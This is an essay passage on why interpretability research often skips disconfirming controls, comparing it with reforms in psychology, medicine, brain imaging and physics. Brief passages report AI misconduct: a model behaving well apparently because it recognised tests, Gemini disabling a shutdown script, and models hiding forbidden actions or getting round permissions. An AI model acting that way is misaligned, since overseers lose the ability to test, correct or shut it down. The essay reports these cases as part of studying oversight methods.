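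Conferences accept some corrections to interpretability claims. ICML published the matrix explanation of the card-shuffling network in 2023 and the rival explanation in 2024. NeurIPS published both the randomisation test for saliency maps and the statistical tests of the IOI circuit. However, all three corrections also offered a new explanation or a new kind of test. A paper that only reported that a known circuit fails a known control might be harder to publish. We also can't see how many critiques reviewers rejected or researchers never wrote.

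The difficulty of publishing corrections better explains why mistakes persist than why the original authors left out a control. It affects those authors mainly by making their mistakes less likely to be exposed. Reviewers could also have asked for the control, but ICML published the matrix explanation without requiring it to outperform a rival explanation.

### Forums, laboratory websites and scattered criticism

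Some interpretability research is never submitted to a conference. Google DeepMind posted its negative results on sparse autoencoders to LessWrong, a discussion forum, and Anthropic publishes much of its work on its own website. In October 2026 Anthropic asked readers to treat a set of early results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper", and said it was unlikely to write papers about some of them. This is an honest way to share early work, but it means that no reviewer sees those results and has the chance to ask for a control.

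Forums make up for some of this by letting experts respond quickly and publicly. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts, Bushnaq pointed out that a language model with a leading SAE inserted into one layer usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people had missed this because SAE papers report the increase in prediction error, or loss, on a linear scale.

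Suppose that loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, a rough figure for illustration. Reducing the loss from 5.0 to 4.5 then takes (5.0/4.5)²⁰ ≈ 8 times as much computing power, while reducing it from 2.0 to 1.5 takes (2.0/1.5)²⁰ ≈ 315 times as much. A linear scale is misleading because it shows both as improvements of 0.5.

Leo Gao replied that one common way of reporting the damage gives misleadingly large scores, and Neel Nanda replied that researchers didn't know how to evaluate an SAE's quality. Both worked on the method, but someone who read only the published papers would have missed these important admissions.

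*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the field's criticism is hard to find. Replies get lost in chat servers, threads may be deleted, and some of the most useful warnings exist only in private messages. Newcomers need these warnings most and are the least likely to know where to look. One of the paper's examples is a comment under a forum post about the IOI circuit, written by a researcher who had retested the circuit with causal scrubbing. This method replaces activity wherever the proposed explanation implies that the replacement shouldn't matter. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, though the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers.

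Another example suggests that some tests that seemed not to have been run had been. When Heap and colleagues published their work on SAEs in random networks, Samuel Marks of Anthropic replied on social media that "this experiment has been done at least 3 times!" Lan and colleagues cite the exchange as useful criticism made outside any paper. Bricken and colleagues' 2023 control was presumably one of the three. If the others were similar, part of the 16-month delay before Heap and colleagues' paper was in publishing the test or noticing earlier versions, rather than in running it.

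The problem also occurs outside interpretability. A 2014 paper on Doc2Vec, a way of turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has said publicly that the other author's results were not reproducible. Schaeffer and colleagues note that finding this out takes laborious searching through comments scattered across the internet.

Lan and colleagues also think checking brings too little reward. In their account, researchers face deadlines and need novel papers, while "cleaning work" on a small part of somebody else's paper earns little prestige. This is plausible, and they work in the field, but they don't count how often criticism gets lost or how often it changes later research.

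Social divisions may scatter criticism further. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe two parallel communities, one that grew out of language-processing research and a newer one that calls its work "mechanistic". The older community already used random-network controls for its probes, so the newer one could have learned from it. But the split can't fully explain why disconfirming tests go unrun, since some researchers in the newer community were using such controls by 2023.

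### Short projects, careers and company interests

Many people enter the field through mentored programmes that last a few months, then apply for jobs with whatever they have produced. This could favour a striking result over a control that might undermine it, though I know of no figures that test this, and some examples point the other way. Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons, done in the Anthropic Fellows Program, compared neurons with several simpler and stronger methods. A control can also make a good first project, because the method already exists and the question is clear.

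Companies have an interest in progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that several recent breakthroughs suggested the field was on the right track towards something like an MRI scan for AI. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The Information reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. The claim that neurons are readable could therefore be worth a lot of money to the company that published it. Funders who want AI to be safe may also prefer good news, though this is a guess.

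None of this shows that anyone left out a test because of money. Companies also have a reason to run disconfirming tests, because a company that relies on a tool to decide whether a model is safe needs to know if the tool doesn't work. Outside researchers usually can't tell which motive prevailed, because companies decide what to publish.

### The missing scoreboard

In much of machine learning, researchers can be careless about statistics and still usually find out whether an idea works. A team with a new way to recognise images, for example, can measure its accuracy on new images. Researchers who learned their habits in machine learning may have brought the same carelessness to interpretability, which has no comparable measure of whether an explanation is true.

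Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild a model's activity with a given number of features. The scores improved, but the team now feels that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, which was the question it cared about. A perfect reconstruction would have meant something, but nobody knew what a slightly smaller error meant or how small the error had to be.

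The team learned more from testing SAE probes on unfamiliar data, where they mostly performed no better. This account is fairly credible because the researchers are criticising their own decisions, though they are also justifying their change of direction.

A shared score does not solve the problem. Reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, has had shared scores for years. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues describe a study that re-examined more than 16 prominent papers from the previous six years and concluded that many of the new algorithms were not the improvements their authors had claimed. Interpretability also had scores, including faithfulness and reconstruction error, but a wrong explanation could do well on them.

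### Anthropic's evaluation of its own tools

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic tried scoring interpretability tools differently, by whether they help someone predict what a model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that a good explanation of a behaviour should let you work out which changes to the prompt would alter it. One of their examples is a coding error by Google's Gemma model. If misleading parameter names caused the error, renaming the parameters should prevent it.

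They built an automated system to produce thousands of such cases:

1. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of many prompts.
2. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviours.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate AI judge checks how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

The team used only the measured effects of the edits and didn't assume that the explanations were right. They showed another AI agent a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words) or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

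None of the tools helped agents predict the results better than reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models, three families of predicting agents and several attempts to get better use out of the tools. In the Gemma example, one tool's output correctly indicated that the model was probably generating a random number between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the misleading names. But other cases, where the tools missed the relevant information or misled the agent, cancelled out such successes. The tools' output usually described the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see, and almost never explained how the prompt caused it.

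The test is limited because anyone who can run the model can try the edit, while companies usually turn to interpretability when they can't get an answer that way. The behaviours were also mostly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. All three tools had helped in earlier tests in which researchers deliberately trained a model to have a hidden behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues then compared their test with Anthropic's practice. Anthropic often uses tools like these in system cards, its reports on new models. Most of the case studies in those reports don't include a comparison with simply reading the transcript, so readers generally can't tell how much the tools added. For example, a system card may say that a model regarded a way around its permissions as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it thought the workaround was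 illegitimate. The researchers conclude that such causal claims are only suggestive when they rest on tool outputs.

Anthropic published a finding that made its own tools look worse and its earlier reports less convincing, which is strong evidence that companies don't always hide unwelcome results. It doesn't settle whether commercial interests delay tests that could produce such results, because Anthropic was already relying on the tools when this test appeared.

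Researchers do not always lose by changing their minds in public. Cammarata writes that the evidence for superposition convinced "much of the field, including me", and that everyone misread it. That is a real admission of error, but the new conclusion is also convenient for Goodfire. It is hard to see what Anthropic gained from its negative result.

### Two laboratories change direction

Two of the field's most influential teams have since changed how they choose their work. Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now starts with a safety goal for advanced AI, then chooses a "proxy task", a measurable problem on a current model that should indicate progress towards that goal. It tries prompting, simple probes and reading the model's written reasoning before more elaborate methods.

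Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to that recognition from the model's activations, its misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them. Nanda (2025) made the same point in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

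Lindsey announced Anthropic's own change a year later. The team now gives more weight to research it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from their text alone. Another is that Anthropic needs to explain actual misconduct by its models, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

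The failure of old claims was only part of the reason both teams changed direction. DeepMind's researchers say their strongest argument for the new approach is that it seems more useful, regardless of what went wrong before. They also admit that interpretability researchers, themselves included, are biased towards "fancy" methods, and that this leads to bad decisions. This bias may be another reason for missing baselines, since a complicated method is less appealing when a simple one does just as well.

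In a comment on the DeepMind post, a long-standing sceptic praised its openness but blamed the field's earlier direction on a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah. Deference to a leading figure could discourage researchers from running disconfirming tests, but the sceptic gave no evidence there that it did.

### Whether usefulness can replace truth

Practical tests are attractive because their failures are easy to see. They can also provide evidence against a claim about what is inside a model, if the claim implies that a method should work. The tests of SAEs on harmful prompts provided this kind of evidence.

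Success is much weaker evidence, because a method can work even if the explanation behind it is mistaken, as the fact edits showed. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger with proxy tasks. A lie detector that only responds when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well and still miss every lie from a model that avoids writing such things. The 8% figure for Claude would also be weak evidence about whether the model recognised tests if subtracting an unrelated direction of the same strength caused as much misbehaviour.

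One of the DeepMind team's investigations shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of its approach. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers asked it to allow the shutdown. They concluded from its written reasoning that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown had absolute priority, it always complied.

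This was a disconfirming test, because continued resistance would have counted against the explanation. But a model with a weak preference for staying on might also obey a firmer instruction. A further control could create the same conflict with an interruption that doesn't switch the model off. If Gemini resisted that interruption equally often, a preference for staying on would be a much less likely explanation.

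*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that a field can't really score its methods on both practical performance and understanding, because the practical score will take over. On this view, interpretability takes extra effort, and if its methods also have to outperform ones that ignore a model's internals, researchers will keep those that do, whether or not they explain anything.

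The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Researchers can give a model a secret goal and ask colleagues to discover it, or make a falsifiable prediction from a proposed explanation and check it. This seems right in principle, and it would lead to more disconfirming tests. However, the team holds work on small models such as GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because findings there may not carry over to advanced systems. Many of the field's best-known circuit claims are about GPT-2 small, so researchers may now see even less reason to check them.

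### The case for exploring first

Some people dispute that early research should face disconfirming tests. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that rival schools in a young science disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving them, and that the field agrees on standards only after one approach has had some clear successes. If interpretability is at that stage, a fixed list of required tests could commit it to the wrong standards.

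In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Imre Lakatos described a research programme as a core of central ideas surrounded by secondary assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers may protect the core by changing one of those assumptions. New programmes usually have known problems from the start, so abandoning them at the first failure would destroy good ideas along with bad ones. But this protection is justified only if the changes lead to new predictions and some of those predictions come true.

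The backup heads in the IOI circuit meet this condition fairly well. Wang and colleagues added them to their explanation after a prediction failed, and another team later found similar self-repair in a larger language model. Superposition meets it less well as an account of neurons, since neither readable nor unreadable neurons could count against it. Still, the research it inspired produced discoveries. Nanda and colleagues credit SAEs with revealing that models track which people and things they can recall facts about.

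Researchers also have practical reasons for patience. Garavan and colleagues found that students who tried hard to refute their ideas did worse than others. Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues describe critics of a defence against adversarial examples who had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. In the comments on DeepMind's announcement, one researcher objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the practical value of their theories, and would have achieved little if they had considered only plans likely to be useful within ten years. The DeepMind team accepts that unplanned research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but thinks that too many researchers already prefer it and that many of them persist too long with unproductive ideas.

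Lan and colleagues think the field benefited from starting without strict rules but now has enough experience to agree on some minimal standards, provided that researchers can revise them. They don't say when the early freedom should have ended. DeepMind's team aims to know within two weeks whether a new direction shows promise. If other researchers can't connect an exploration to a measurable task, the team advises them to extend it only once. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, according to the DeepMind team's post, explores freely until an explanation emerges and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check.

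A single testing deadline for the whole field would make little sense, because some claims are ready for testing long before others. Exploring an idea without testing it is easiest to defend while researchers are still deciding whether to believe it themselves. It is hard to defend once other people rely on the idea as a finding. At least 14 studies had used edits to confirm where a model stores a fact before Hase and colleagues tested whether edits can confirm this. Leaving an explanation untested is even harder to defend when a company uses it to reassure the public about a new model.

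Researchers can't use a field's youth to justify skipping disconfirming tests once they say its exploratory stage is over. Bricken and colleagues in effect said this when they called the next main obstacle one of engineering. If a field is ready to spend heavily on scaling up a method, it is ready to compare that method with a simple baseline.

When a good control is already known and easy to run, testing a method interferes little with exploring it. Bricken and colleagues ran their random-weights control while they were still exploring a new method, and they didn't need agreed standards or a mature field to do it.

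## How other experimental sciences came to run such tests

Researchers in older fields also skipped controls they knew how to run. Psychologists, medical researchers, brain-imaging researchers and particle physicists eventually adopted rules that made some of these controls routine, and in three of the four fields somebody has measured what changed afterwards. Some controls took substantial resources and others took almost none, so these histories help show which obstacles mattered.

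### Psychology and registered reports

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published repeats of 100 experiments from three leading journals. According to a summary in *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results*, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant support for a claim, but only 36% of the repeats did.

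*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, is a newer project that covered more of the social sciences, testing claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The typical repeat was almost certain to detect an effect of the original size, yet only 49.3% of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original was wrong, because the two studies may have differed in some important way. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on how the team defined success.

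Psychologists could have suspected a problem just by counting the positive results in their journals. Let t be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let power be the chance that a study detects a real effect. With the usual threshold of 0.05,

share of positive results = t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05.

About 96% of ordinary psychology papers report results that support their hypotheses. Even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need a statistical power of 96% to produce that share, and most studies in the field have had less. Many negative results must therefore have gone unpublished, or researchers must have changed their hypotheses or analyses after seeing the data.

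Psychology journals began offering a remedy, the registered report, in 2013. It splits peer review into two stages:

1. The authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data.
2. Reviewers ask for changes, which may include extra controls. If they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the authors keep to the plan.
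3. The authors run the study and write it up, labelling any unplanned analysis as exploratory.
4. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that the evidence supports the conclusions. They can't reject the paper because the result is disappointing.

This makes a control worth more to the researcher who runs it. In the invented example of a researcher choosing whether to run one, running it was worth 6.7 points and skipping it was worth 10, mainly because a failed finding left nothing to publish. If the journal will publish the paper whether or not the finding holds up, and the paper is worth 11 points either way, running the control is worth 11 − 1 = 10. The researcher then loses nothing by running it, and even a small risk that somebody else will expose a mistake makes running it the better choice.

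*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports with the first in each of 152 ordinary papers. The results were positive in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Many registered reports are replications, but excluding those raised the 44% only to 50%, according to the paper's preprint. If the registered studies had a power of 90%, the formula above implies that about 46% of their hypotheses were true.

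The format may not have caused the whole difference. Researchers who choose it may be unusually careful, or may save it for risky hypotheses because they know the journal will publish a negative result. But a gap of about 50 percentage points is hard to explain without a lot of selective reporting in ordinary papers.

Pre-registration without a journal's promise to publish seems to do much less. *Preregistration in practice* cites two earlier comparisons. In one, 64% of pre-registered studies had positive results, against 79% of other studies, and in the second, 48% did, against 66%, though both pre-registered groups included some registered reports. Its own comparison of 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered found no drop in positive results. One likely reason is that a filed plan limits what authors can do with their data but leaves editors free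 to prefer positive results.

Neither reform ensures that a field asks good questions. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues that psychologists still pursue publishable results instead of problems, and that disconnected findings would not add up to much even if all were replicable.

### Clinical trials and registration

Medical researchers had a similar problem with choosing results after the fact. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes. If the drug does nothing and the researchers measure ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one of them significantly favours the drug by luck is

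1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%.

Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data could therefore report a success for about one useless drug in five.

A 1997 US law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000, where researchers have to name a trial's primary outcome in advance. By 2005, leading medical journals would publish only registered trials.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large drug and dietary supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

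The later trials' other outcomes are the best evidence that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main result afterwards, they could have reported a success in about half of the trials, which is close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using placebos barely changed (60% before and 64% after). Companies had helped fund or supply 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have produced more positive results, if anything. Ordinary heart care may also have improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and this is harder to rule out. The institute had also become much more involved in designing and running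 trials. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, Kaplan and Irvin can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000, and they decline to call registration the cause.

Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials on their list started before the registry opened, so researchers can't have registered them there at the outset. Registration could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have influenced how they designed those trials.

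### The dead salmon and the arithmetic of many tests

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels and tests each one for activity related to a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to work out what the people were feeling. A common analysis wrongly identified 16 voxels as active, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

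The team had tested 8,064 voxels and counted a voxel as active if p was below 0.001. If nothing is happening and the tests are independent, luck alone should produce about

8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8

active voxels, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or more than 99.9%. The false positives can look like a real brain region because researchers smooth the images, which makes neighbouring voxels resemble one another.

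The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive at 5%, each voxel would need a p-value below 0.05 / 8,064 ≈ 0.000006. This is stricter than necessary when neighbouring voxels are similar, so Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections. They found no active voxels with either, even after relaxing the permitted error rate to 25%.

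Researchers who skipped the correction for multiple comparisons may have thought they were already being careful. As *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* points out, a threshold of 0.001 is 50 times stricter than the usual 0.05. But with 100,000 voxels it still allows about 100 false positives.

Correction for multiple comparisons was well known and came with every major fMRI software package. In a later journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted how many 2008 papers in five journals had used it, and their figures add up to 347 out of 490, or 71%. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had. They concluded that researchers skipped the correction because they didn't want to risk losing their results, not because it was difficult. They hadn't asked the researchers, so this is an inference, but effort or ignorance seems unlikely to explain much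 of the gap.

Practice improved a great deal over the following years. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) found that 95.6% of 388 papers from 2017 corrected for multiple tests. An earlier survey of papers from 2007 to 2012 had found 59%, though two others that concentrated on leading journals had found 81% and 94%. The salmon study became famous, but these surveys can't show how much of the change it caused. Other critics were making similar points, and two journals published guidelines in 2016.

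### False positives in corrected results

Even the corrected results were less reliable than they seemed. Many studies test clusters of neighbouring voxels instead of single voxels. The software first keeps every voxel that passes a preliminary threshold, then tests whether any cluster of them is larger than chance would produce. This test depends on a mathematical assumption about how similar nearby voxels are.

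In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested common fMRI analysis methods on data that should show no effect. They analysed resting scans of 499 healthy people as if the people had been doing a task. *Cluster Failure Revisited* (2018) explains that they also split healthy people into two random groups and looked for differences. A sound method should find an effect in about 5% of such analyses. According to the 2016 paper's summary, quoted on Andrew Gelman's blog (2016), the most common software packages had false-positive rates of up to 70% across 3 million analyses. In the same summary, the researchers wrote that, surprisingly, nobody had validated the methods on real data in the 25 years since fMRI began.

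The delay was partly practical, because a convincing test needed many real scans and researchers had only recently begun to share enough of them.

The critics also overstated their case. They wrote that their results called some 40,000 studies into question, which was roughly the size of the entire fMRI literature. In NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols said he regretted the number and made a rough estimate of how many papers had used the worst setting, a preliminary threshold of 0.01 or looser:

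40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600.

The fractions are the shares of papers that contained original data, corrected for multiple tests, used clusters, and chose that setting. He estimated that another 13,000 papers had not corrected for multiple tests. The journal at first declined to print a correction, saying that it changed an interpretation and not a fact, but later agreed.

Scott Slotnick argued that resting scans can't stand in for an absence of signal, because resting brains are active in organised ways. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, replied that they had also randomly split people doing the same task into two groups and found the same rates of false positives. This is a strong reply, because two random halves of a similar group shouldn't differ, whatever their brains are doing. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates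 in statistical parametric mapping* objected instead that the method fails only when the preliminary threshold is too loose, and that experts already knew this.

Even if experts knew about the problem, many users had not acted on it. Yeung found that 53% of the 2017 studies that looked for clusters used a looser threshold than the recommended 0.001 or didn't report one, compared with about 61% in a survey of papers from 2010 and 2011. Among users of FSL, a package with a default threshold of 0.01, only 23% met the recommendation, up from 20%. Nearly everyone applied a correction, but many seem to have kept the default settings.

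### Seventy teams and one dataset

Researchers can also get different answers by making different reasonable choices in their analysis. In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a study in which 70 teams analysed the same fMRI data. The data came from 108 people making risky decisions, and the teams answered nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*).

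No two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way. On one question 84% of the teams answered yes, on three others about 6% did, and on the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. If 30% of teams answer yes to a question, two teams chosen at random will disagree 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, and someone who read only one team's paper could not have known about this disagreement.

The study measured the problem but did not produce a rule to solve it. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, attribute some of the variation in such projects to avoidable mistakes. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) ran 24 typical analyses on scans of 1,080 people so that others could study the differences. They still describe the root causes as an open question. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* mentions two similar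 projects begun by researchers who measure the brain's electrical activity.

Mahale's study of the IOI circuit addressed a similar question about interpretability, but in that study one person ran every combination of published options, including some that few researchers would choose. The 70 teams each made the choices they thought best, so their disagreement is better evidence about normal practice.

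### Blind analysis in particle physics

Particle physicists try to guard against a bias that can affect even honest and careful corrections. Suppose the accepted value of a quantity is 10.0 and a team's first analysis gives 10.6. The team searches for mistakes, finds a real one, corrects it to get 10.2, and stops searching. If the first result had been 10.1, the team wouldn't have searched as hard and might have missed a mistake of the same size. Results drift towards the expected value because researchers stop checking when they like the answer.

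Robert Millikan's early measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, later physicists approached the right value in small steps because they looked harder for errors when their results were far from Millikan's.

In a blind analysis, the team can't see the answer until it has finished checking its work. For example, a computer can add a secret number, R, to the result x. The team sees only x + R, so it can't tell whether the result matches expectations, but it can still run checks. If two halves of the data give x₁ + R and x₂ + R, their difference is x₁ − x₂, which should be close to zero. Once the team is satisfied, it stops changing the analysis, removes R and publishes the result. Physicists searching for a rare particle often hide the part of the data where the particle would show up, and use the rest to choose their selection rules.

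A team at Fermilab was measuring the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Two physicists from outside the team set one of the experiment's clocks to a secret frequency, which the team needed to calculate its final answer. The team completed its analysis before voting to reveal the frequency.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of blinding in particle physics as Scheel and colleagues did for registered reports, so the case for blinding rests on the reasoning above and on historical examples. Blinding also addresses a narrower problem than the lack of a control, since a team can blind its analysis perfectly and still never test a rival explanation. In interpretability, blinding would be most useful where people judge by eye. For example, someone rating whether features are understandable shouldn't know which ones came from a network with random weights.

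### A microprocessor as a test of method

All of these rules reduce the risk of a false positive, but they do much less to show whether a true finding amounts to an explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this by applying neuroscience methods to a system that engineers fully understand. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip from early home computers and game consoles. They could record or disable any transistor while the chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*.

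They began with the equivalent of ablation, disabling one transistor at a time. This had no effect in 1,565 cases and kept every game from starting in 1,560, which leaves at most 385 transistors that stopped some games and not others. No transistor has the job of running one particular game, even if disabling it stops only that game. Suppose a transistor helps to carry a digit in addition, and only *Donkey Kong* needs that step while starting up. Disabling it would stop only *Donkey Kong*, every time. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would describe the researcher's choice of games instead of what the transistor does.

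Other methods also found real patterns that were easy to misread:

| Method | What it found | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A few with a strong preference for certain brightness levels | The ones examined had no direct role in setting brightness |
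| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Several influences between regions | Some were right, but the method missed an obvious one |
| Summarising all the activity with six patterns | Patterns that matched the clock and the memory signal | Both signals are real, but knowing this barely explains how the chip computes |

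The last row is perhaps the most relevant to sparse autoencoders and probes. The method recovered variables that the chip uses, so it would probably have passed a control with random activity. But the researchers were still nowhere near explaining how the chip reads an instruction, carries it out and stores the answer.

Jonas and Kording describe the experiment as a check on the naive use of neuroscience methods, and it doesn't show that those methods are useless. They studied only three games, each involving many operations at once, and they suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single calculation. They already knew how the chip worked and judged for themselves that the results fell short. A stronger test would give the recordings to a team that didn't know the design and let it combine methods and choose its own experiments.

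Interpretability researchers can meet some of these objections. They can write thousands of prompts that differ in one respect, as Wang and colleagues did with names, which comes closer to isolating one operation. They can also practise on networks with known circuits, as Shi and colleagues did with two compiled networks. But a method that works on a small compiled network may fail on a trained language model, and nobody has the equivalent of the chip's design for those models.

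### How far the comparison goes

The table compares the practical conditions for running a control in each field.

| Field | Typical control or safeguard | Main cost | Who can insist on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Repeat the study | New participants and months of work | Journals |
| Clinical trials | Name the primary outcome in advance | Little, beside a trial costing over $500,000 a year | Lawmakers, funders and journals |
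| Brain imaging | Correct for many tests | A software setting | Journals |
| Particle physics | Hide the result during analysis | Extra time and organisation | The experimental team itself |
| Interpretability | Repeat the analysis on a random network | From one pass through a network to weeks on a GPU | Mostly the researchers themselves |

Unlike researchers in the other fields on this list, interpretability researchers can make an exact copy of the network they study, change any part of it, and run it again as often as they like. A psychologist can't restore participants to their state before an experiment, and a doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this access, together with the ease of building null models, as a reason for optimism.

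This makes cost a weaker excuse in interpretability than in psychology or medicine. But the brain-imaging case suggests that researchers may avoid even a cheap control if they could lose a result by running it.

The statistical lesson of the salmon study applies only partly to interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a close imitation of that study, in which the team searched a randomised BERT for activity correlated with the sentiment of 300 film reviews. Many correlations passed the usual threshold, and the team expects a correction for multiple tests to remove them. That correction would not help with probes, which can beat guessing by a wide margin even on a random network. Researchers who borrowed the correction from brain imaging but not the null model would miss this more serious problem.

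Interpretability researchers often don't know the right answer, but neither did fMRI researchers, and particle physicists hide their results because they don't know the true value. Eklund and colleagues needed only a case where the right answer was "nothing", and interpretability researchers can easily produce such cases. They are worse off when they need a case where the right answer is a known *something* in a realistic model. A doctor can count deaths to find out whether a drug that looked promising in the laboratory keeps people alive, but no comparable outcome would settle whether 26 heads really divide the work of finding a name in the way Wang and colleagues described.

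The objects of study also change much faster in interpretability. Human hearts and brains are much the same as they were in 1990, so a trial or a scan can be worth repeating decades later. By the time somebody tests a claim about a language model, most researchers may have moved on to a newer model with a different design, as happened with the neurons that people found unreadable in 2023. Researchers therefore gain less from checking old claims about particular models. Controls on methods remain more useful, because researchers apply the same methods to newer models.

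The largest difference between these sciences and interpretability is probably enforcement. Medical researchers registered their trials once the law, their funders and the main journals all required it. Registered reports work because a journal makes a binding promise to publish before anyone knows the result. Nobody has comparable power over interpretability, because no regulator approves claims about circuits and teams can publish on their own websites. The closest precedent is particle physics, which adopted blind analysis without a regulator. But particle physics experiments need hundreds of people to agree on a single result, so colleagues can refuse to sign a paper that ignored the team's rules, a check that small interpretability teams don't have.

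Older fields were also slow to act. In 1966, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested judging studies by their procedures, without regard to their results, but mainstream journals only began doing this, through registered reports, 47 years later. Brain-imaging researchers used their standard software for decades before Eklund and colleagues tested it on real scans. Most of the controls on interpretability methods and circuits came within four years of the claims they tested. That is quick by comparison, although running a control once is easier than getting a whole field to adopt it.

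## Attempts to get the tests run

Researchers who want more disconfirming tests have built better tools, set pass marks in advance, proposed rules for papers, and handed the checking to AI agents. Each approach removes a different obstacle. If tests become common once an obstacle is gone, that obstacle probably mattered, and if they stay rare, something else was probably holding researchers back. Most of these attempts date from 2026, which is too recent to judge them by their uptake, but one has been available since 2022.

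### Causal scrubbing

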